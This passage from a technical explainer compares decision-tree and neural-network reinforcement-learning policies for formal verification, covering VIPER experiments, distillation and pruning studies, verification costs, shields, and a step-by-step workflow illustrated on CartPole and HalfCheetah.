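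The researchers then computed the tree's robustness radius at five random states, which took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For comparison, they trained a separate network on the same seven numbers and ran Reluplex on it at the same states. Four runs took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour.

They also compared VIPER with DAGGER, an older imitation method that treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. VIPER gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose a lot of future reward. In the pole task, a state where either push works would get little weight, while a state where the wrong push lets the pole fall would get a lot. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each return.

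| Return on Pong | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Gaining the last point of return made VIPER's tree six times as large. The largest DAGGER tree has about ten times as many nodes as VIPER's, and computing robustness on it took 12 to 14 times as long, at 36 to 40 seconds per state. This is close to the linear growth that the theory predicts.

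Three smaller experiments test other tasks:

- In a simplified Pong with a known model of the ball, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. The solver Z3 still found a losing start near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. Besides the added node described earlier, lengthening the paddle by one unit also removed the failure. Each verification took under five seconds.
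- For a pole on a cart, a tree with a single split reached the maximum return of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics.
- For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network it imitated. The researchers did not verify this tree.

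In simplified Pong, the tree lost from a starting position where the network it imitated did not, so imitation introduced this mistake. The network may have other mistakes that nobody has found.

### What the Pong timings can support

On the four states where Reluplex finished, it took 4 to 224 times as long as the tree computation. Several features of the experiment make these ratios a poor guide to what an engineer would see today.

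The tree imitates the deep Q-network, but Reluplex checked a separately trained network. The paper doesn't report that network's size or return, so a smaller one might have played as well and taken less time to check.

The tree computation was also more precise. It was accurate to 0.00001, whereas Reluplex answers yes-or-no questions, so the researchers called it four times per state to locate the radius to within 0.1. If each call halves the interval, matching the tree's precision would take about 14 more calls per state, which would have favoured the tree even more. A one-step check, however, needs only one Reluplex call.

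Both programs were slow by current standards. The tree computation used linear programs, whereas the leaf-box algorithm, at ten million nodes per second, would process 769 nodes in under 0.1 milliseconds. Network verifiers have also improved greatly since Reluplex.

Five states are too few to estimate a typical ratio, but they show that the time to check one network can vary at least 300-fold from state to state, while the tree took about the same time at every state. An engineer can predict how long a tree check will take by counting nodes, but has to run a network check to learn how long it takes.

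### Comparing classes without comparing solvers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, do not compare verification times across policy classes. They argue that the programs for trees and networks differ too much for the times to be comparable, and they criticize the VIPER comparison for this reason.

This is a good reason not to treat solver time as a measure of how simple a class is. But an engineer will use the best available program for each class, so differences between programs still matter in practice. A fair test would use the best verifier for each class on policies with similar returns on the same task. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) reported that there was no established benchmark covering both accuracy and verification across model classes. Kohler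 and colleagues' study does not fill this gap, because it times only networks.

Their study is still the broadest comparison of return. They distilled expert networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, of which 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were linear functions, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and ReLU networks. To compare them, they rewrote each policy as a plain Python program and measured its size in bytes and how long it took to choose an action.

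The verification experiment used 500 random questions per environment, each with a random region of states and a random set of actions. The reported times come from the network verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and include only the questions it answered with "no violation". Verification time grew roughly exponentially with network size. This supports choosing the smallest network that does the job, but it doesn't predict the verification time for a given policy, because the largest network listed was only 16 × 16 and random questions may be easier or harder to verify than real safety requirements.

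No policy class gave the best balance between return and simplicity on every task. A ReLU network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong, while no small policy of any class solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs. These rankings depend on the sizes and training methods tested. The trees had far fewer leaves than VIPER's axis-aligned trees need on Lunar Lander.

### How much return a tree gives up

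In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows average returns for eight of their ten tasks.

| Task | Inputs | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | -102 | -101 |
| CartPole | 4 | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 6 | -86 | -84 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 233 | 149 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 8 | 236 | 262 |
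| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees came close to the networks or beat them with up to eight inputs, but lost about half of the return with 17. Ringer and Tokic attribute this loss to the limit on leaves. The expert's strength also matters. VIPER's half-cheetah tree kept 96% of its expert's return, but that expert was much weaker, and the tree's return of 4,014 was below the 5,023 in this table.

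Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones in batches, and runs the policy again. If the return has dropped too far, it halves the batch and tries again. On CartPole, this cut the tree to six leaves without reducing the return.

On Lunar Lander with continuous actions, the return did not fall steadily as the trees got smaller. It was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126, 206.4 with 32 and 168.2 with 31. The standard deviation of the return was around 100 or more at all these sizes, so these differences may be partly noise. Even averaging 100 episodes gives a standard error of about 9 when the standard deviation is 91, so anyone looking for the smallest adequate tree should test each size over many episodes.

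Training a tree directly avoids the losses from imitation. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains an axis-aligned tree by gradient descent. The tree makes yes-or-no splits when it acts, but the training step replaces each split with a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. A neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the final policy is the tree alone.

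SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes. Marton and colleagues report that the trees' returns are comparable to those of networks in most of their environments and better in those with categorical inputs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) concludes that trees suit categorical environments best, because axis-aligned splits separate categories well.

### A high return does not mean a safe policy

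A policy can earn a high return and still fail in rare cases. König and colleagues trained 21 VIPER trees for CartPole, with leaf limits from 2 to 128, and tried to prove that each keeps the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. They could not prove this for any tree, and for 20 of them they found real starting states that lead to failure.

Three of these trees had returns of at least 490 out of 500. One of the three failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test with 1,000 episodes has about a 0.012% chance of finding such a failure, and a test would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance. The verifier did prove that all three trees are safe for the first ten steps, the horizon in the original VIPER experiment.

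### Step 1: write the checks

An engineer should write each requirement as a region of states and a forbidden output before training anything, because the requirements determine which classes are practical. If the region and the output are both defined by linear inequalities, the same requirement works for a tree and a network. Marzari and colleagues recommend the VNN-LIB format, which lets standard network verifiers read the requirement without a model of the environment.

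It is easy to reverse the output condition by mistake. In Marzari and colleagues' example of a robot facing an obstacle, the output set should contain the unsafe outputs, but the printed condition covers the cases where turning scores higher than going forward, which are safe. A verifier given that condition would report a violation whenever the robot turned correctly. Running the check on two constant policies catches this error. It should fail for a policy that always takes the forbidden action and pass for one that never does.

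A requirement such as "the pole never falls" needs a multi-step check or a set of one-step rules that together imply it. Kohler and colleagues say that designing questions to cover every risk is an open problem, so a policy that passes every check on the list can still be unsafe in some respect.

### Step 2: note the inputs and the horizon

The next things to record are the number of inputs, how many are yes/no signals, and how many steps each requirement covers. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict from an environment's properties how simple a good policy can be. The number of inputs was the most useful property for predicting how long a policy takes to choose an action, with an importance of 81%.

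The table shows how much computation a one-step check on a box takes, where n is the number of leaves per tree and d is the number of inputs.

| Model class | Cost of a one-step check | What the exponent depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | about n × d steps | nothing, since the time is linear in n |
| Oblique tree | one linear program per leaf | the number of yes/no inputs |
| Ensemble of stumps, two actions | sorting the thresholds | nothing |
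| Large-spread ensemble, two actions | one pass over the trees for a box with sides of at most 2ε | nothing for one small box, and d for a large region cut into such boxes |
| Other ensembles of K trees | NP-complete, with a bound of about n^K or (2Kn)^d | K or d |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer of m units | NP-complete, with about m^d linear programs | d |
| ReLU network, h hidden layers | NP-complete | h × d, or the number of units that can switch in the region |

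If the region is a polytope, an axis-aligned tree needs one linear program per leaf, and checking an ensemble of stumps becomes NP-complete.

Raw image inputs and long horizons are both reasons for caution about choosing a decision tree. The VIPER experiment on Pong and the Atari experiments by Kohler and colleagues all replaced the screen with a list of objects or measurements. Verifying a single tree is guaranteed to take polynomial time only for a fixed number of steps.

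### Step 3: distil to the smallest tree that keeps the return

The simplest approach is to train trees with 8, 16, 32 leaves and so on, measure the return of each, and stop when it levels off. Kohler and colleagues found that imitating the expert only on states it visits works poorly compared with methods that also collect the states the student tree visits. A small error takes the student to states the expert never reaches, and it needs examples there too.

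Pruning can shrink the tree further, but removing the least visited nodes is risky because they may handle rare and dangerous states. The one-step check takes microseconds on a small tree, so the engineer can run it after each pruning step and reject any step that introduces a violation.

The tree is failing if its return is still rising at the largest size that the training data can support, or if it often disagrees with the expert. Neither result proves that no good small tree exists. *SPOT* (2025) points out that greedy methods such as CART, which VIPER uses, choose one split at a time and can produce arbitrarily poor trees. The number of possible trees also grows too fast for an exhaustive search, except in very small cases.

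Better input features sometimes make a decision tree match its source network more closely. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled neural network policies for groups of drones into trees. Trees that used the 14 raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2% of test states. With 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9%. These trees had about 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes each.

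Designed features complicate the check, because a box over features includes combinations that no real state produces. A bound on distance, for instance, limits the two coordinates jointly and nonlinearly. Farooq and Iqbal placed the drones on a grid and rewrote every split as a condition on whole-number coordinates, so that a model checker could evaluate it. They also tested the original networks in simulation, and the measured probabilities differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. The simulations provide evidence about the networks, but the proof applies only to the model built from the trees.

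The expert policy can also make it harder to get a small tree. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a fruit-picking problem in which the default method produced a tree with 15 layers, because the expert chose arbitrarily between equally good actions and the available tests didn't suit the task. Adding tests such as "this fruit has the most left" and searching for a policy that fits in a small tree gave a compact rule within a minute. Neither change was enough alone. Tests like these compare several inputs, so they need the method for oblique trees.

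### Step 4: check the tree

The engineer should run every check on the exact tree that will be deployed, after all pruning and rounding. It is worth looking at the splits first, because the leaf-box algorithm doesn't cover splits that combine inputs. According to Marton and colleagues, the distillation method that Ringer and Tokic use can produce such splits.

Adding a few splits to the tree usually repairs a violation of a one-step requirement, and the engineer then repeats all the checks and measures the return again. If the return falls sharply, the requirement conflicts with the task, and a different policy class may not help.

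Multi-step violations are harder to repair because the mistake may lie many steps before the failure. König and colleagues trace each violating set of states back along the actions that led to it, and resume training with half of the episodes starting from the earlier states. The table compares their method with the same training and verification loop without these starting states.

| Task | Before | With traced starting states | Without them |
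|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average steps proven safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| MountainCar, runs proven to reach the goal in 200 steps | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

Most of the gain therefore came from further training and keeping only policies that verified at least as well. On CartPole, the average return fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest that it fell because the extra training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. On MountainCar, the return rose from 84 to 92.

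When verification fails here, it is usually because the verifier runs out of memory. This happened in 40 of the 48 CartPole runs with traced starting states, even on a large graphics processor. Such a run proves safety only up to the step it reached.

### Step 5: try another class

If no tree of reasonable size keeps the return, the reason for the failure suggests what to try next.

An oblique tree is a good choice when the right action depends on a combination of inputs, such as angle plus velocity. It may be a poor choice if returns vary widely between training runs, or if the number of linear programs needed to verify it doubles with each yes/no input.

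A restricted ensemble suits a policy whose score is a sum of separate effects. Stumps are the simplest choice when the policy has two actions and the input region is a box, and a large-spread ensemble allows deeper trees when there are many inputs. If the solver's bound for an ordinary ensemble stops improving long before it settles the verification question, the ensemble needs fewer trees.

A ReLU network is reasonable for up to about six inputs and a few hundred units. For anything larger, the engineer should time a verifier on an early version. If it often times out, the network needs fewer units or certified training.

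When every policy class fails, a designer can add a shield, a fixed rule that overrides the policy's action at runtime. For a one-step requirement, the shield tests whether the state is in the region and, if so, replaces the forbidden action with a permitted one. This works for any policy, including a large network, and the rule itself is easy to check. König and colleagues note that the shield must stay in place during operation. The shield also changes what the agent does next, so a shielded policy can have a lower return or fail later for a different reason.

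### A policy with 4 inputs

CartPole has four inputs: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. Suppose there are two requirements, with angles in radians:

- Never push left when θ is between 0.1 and 0.2 and ω is between 0 and 1.
- Never push right when θ is between -0.2 and -0.1 and ω is between -1 and 0.

The cart's position and velocity can take any value. A tree that splits only on ω can't meet both requirements, because it takes the same action at θ = 0.1 and θ = -0.1 when ω is 0. This tree with four leaves meets both:

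The policy pushes right if θ > 0.09 and left if θ ≤ -0.09. Otherwise, it pushes left if ω ≤ 0 and right if ω > 0.

The one-step check of the tree takes a few comparisons. The engineer still has to measure the tree's return, and can add leaves until the pole stays up. Published results suggest that few are needed, since Ringer and Tokic kept the return with six leaves. A modern verifier would probably check a small network quickly too, so with four inputs the one-step check alone is a weak reason to prefer a tree. The tree's advantages are a short proof that a person can read and a predictable checking time.

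The horizon matters more. If the pole must stay up for 200 steps, neither a high return nor a successful one-step check is enough, as the 20 failing VIPER trees show. König and colleagues' repair method is the natural one to try next, but their proofs for this task covered only about 93 steps on average.

Proving that the pole stays balanced for unlimited time needs a different kind of policy. The VIPER paper describes a tree with one split and a linear function at each leaf, trained to imitate a controller from control theory. In 3.9 seconds, a solver found a region from which this tree returns the pole to its balanced position, under a polynomial approximation of the physics. The region contains all states in which each input is within 0.03 of zero. These states fill only 13% of the usual starting region, where each input may be up to 0.05 from zero, so the guarantee may not cover every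 start. Neither the ordinary VIPER tree nor the network it imitated was stable, although both had a perfect return.

### A policy with 17 inputs

HalfCheetah has 17 inputs, and its six outputs set the forces at the robot's joints. A requirement might limit the force at one joint while the body pitches forward. The input region for that requirement restricts one or two inputs and lets the others take any value in their range.

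A tree is easy to verify over this region, since a full pass over VIPER's 9,757-node tree would take about a millisecond even if the region touched every leaf. The free inputs make a network harder to verify because they let many units switch on or off. Splitting each input range once would produce 131,072 boxes, and the control benchmarks that current verifiers solve reliably have at most six inputs.

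The tree's drawback is its lower return. Kohler and colleagues count a return of 3,000 as solving the task, and both published trees exceed it. If that is enough, the engineer can deploy the tree and check it. If the application needs a return close to the 8,898 of Ringer and Tokic's network, an axis-aligned tree with a thousand leaves falls far short. More leaves might help, but for a boundary that weights all 17 inputs equally, a tree would need about two million leaves for a 5% error, so adding leaves could quickly become impractical.

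The next candidate is an oblique tree with a linear function at each leaf, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found far better than constant-action trees on this task. Checking the force limit on such a tree takes one linear program per leaf. An ensemble of stumps is also possible, but there is little evidence about the return it could reach. A limit on one joint's force involves a single sum, so having six outputs doesn't make the ensemble harder to check.

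If only a network maintains the return, the engineer can narrow the region to states that the robot reaches, for example by adding inequalities that link the joint angles. If the verifier still times out, a shield that caps the force in the region guarantees this requirement without verifying the network. A multi-step guarantee is much less realistic. König and colleagues' verifier needs a model of the environment. It has handled two and four inputs, but with four it ran out of memory before 200 steps.
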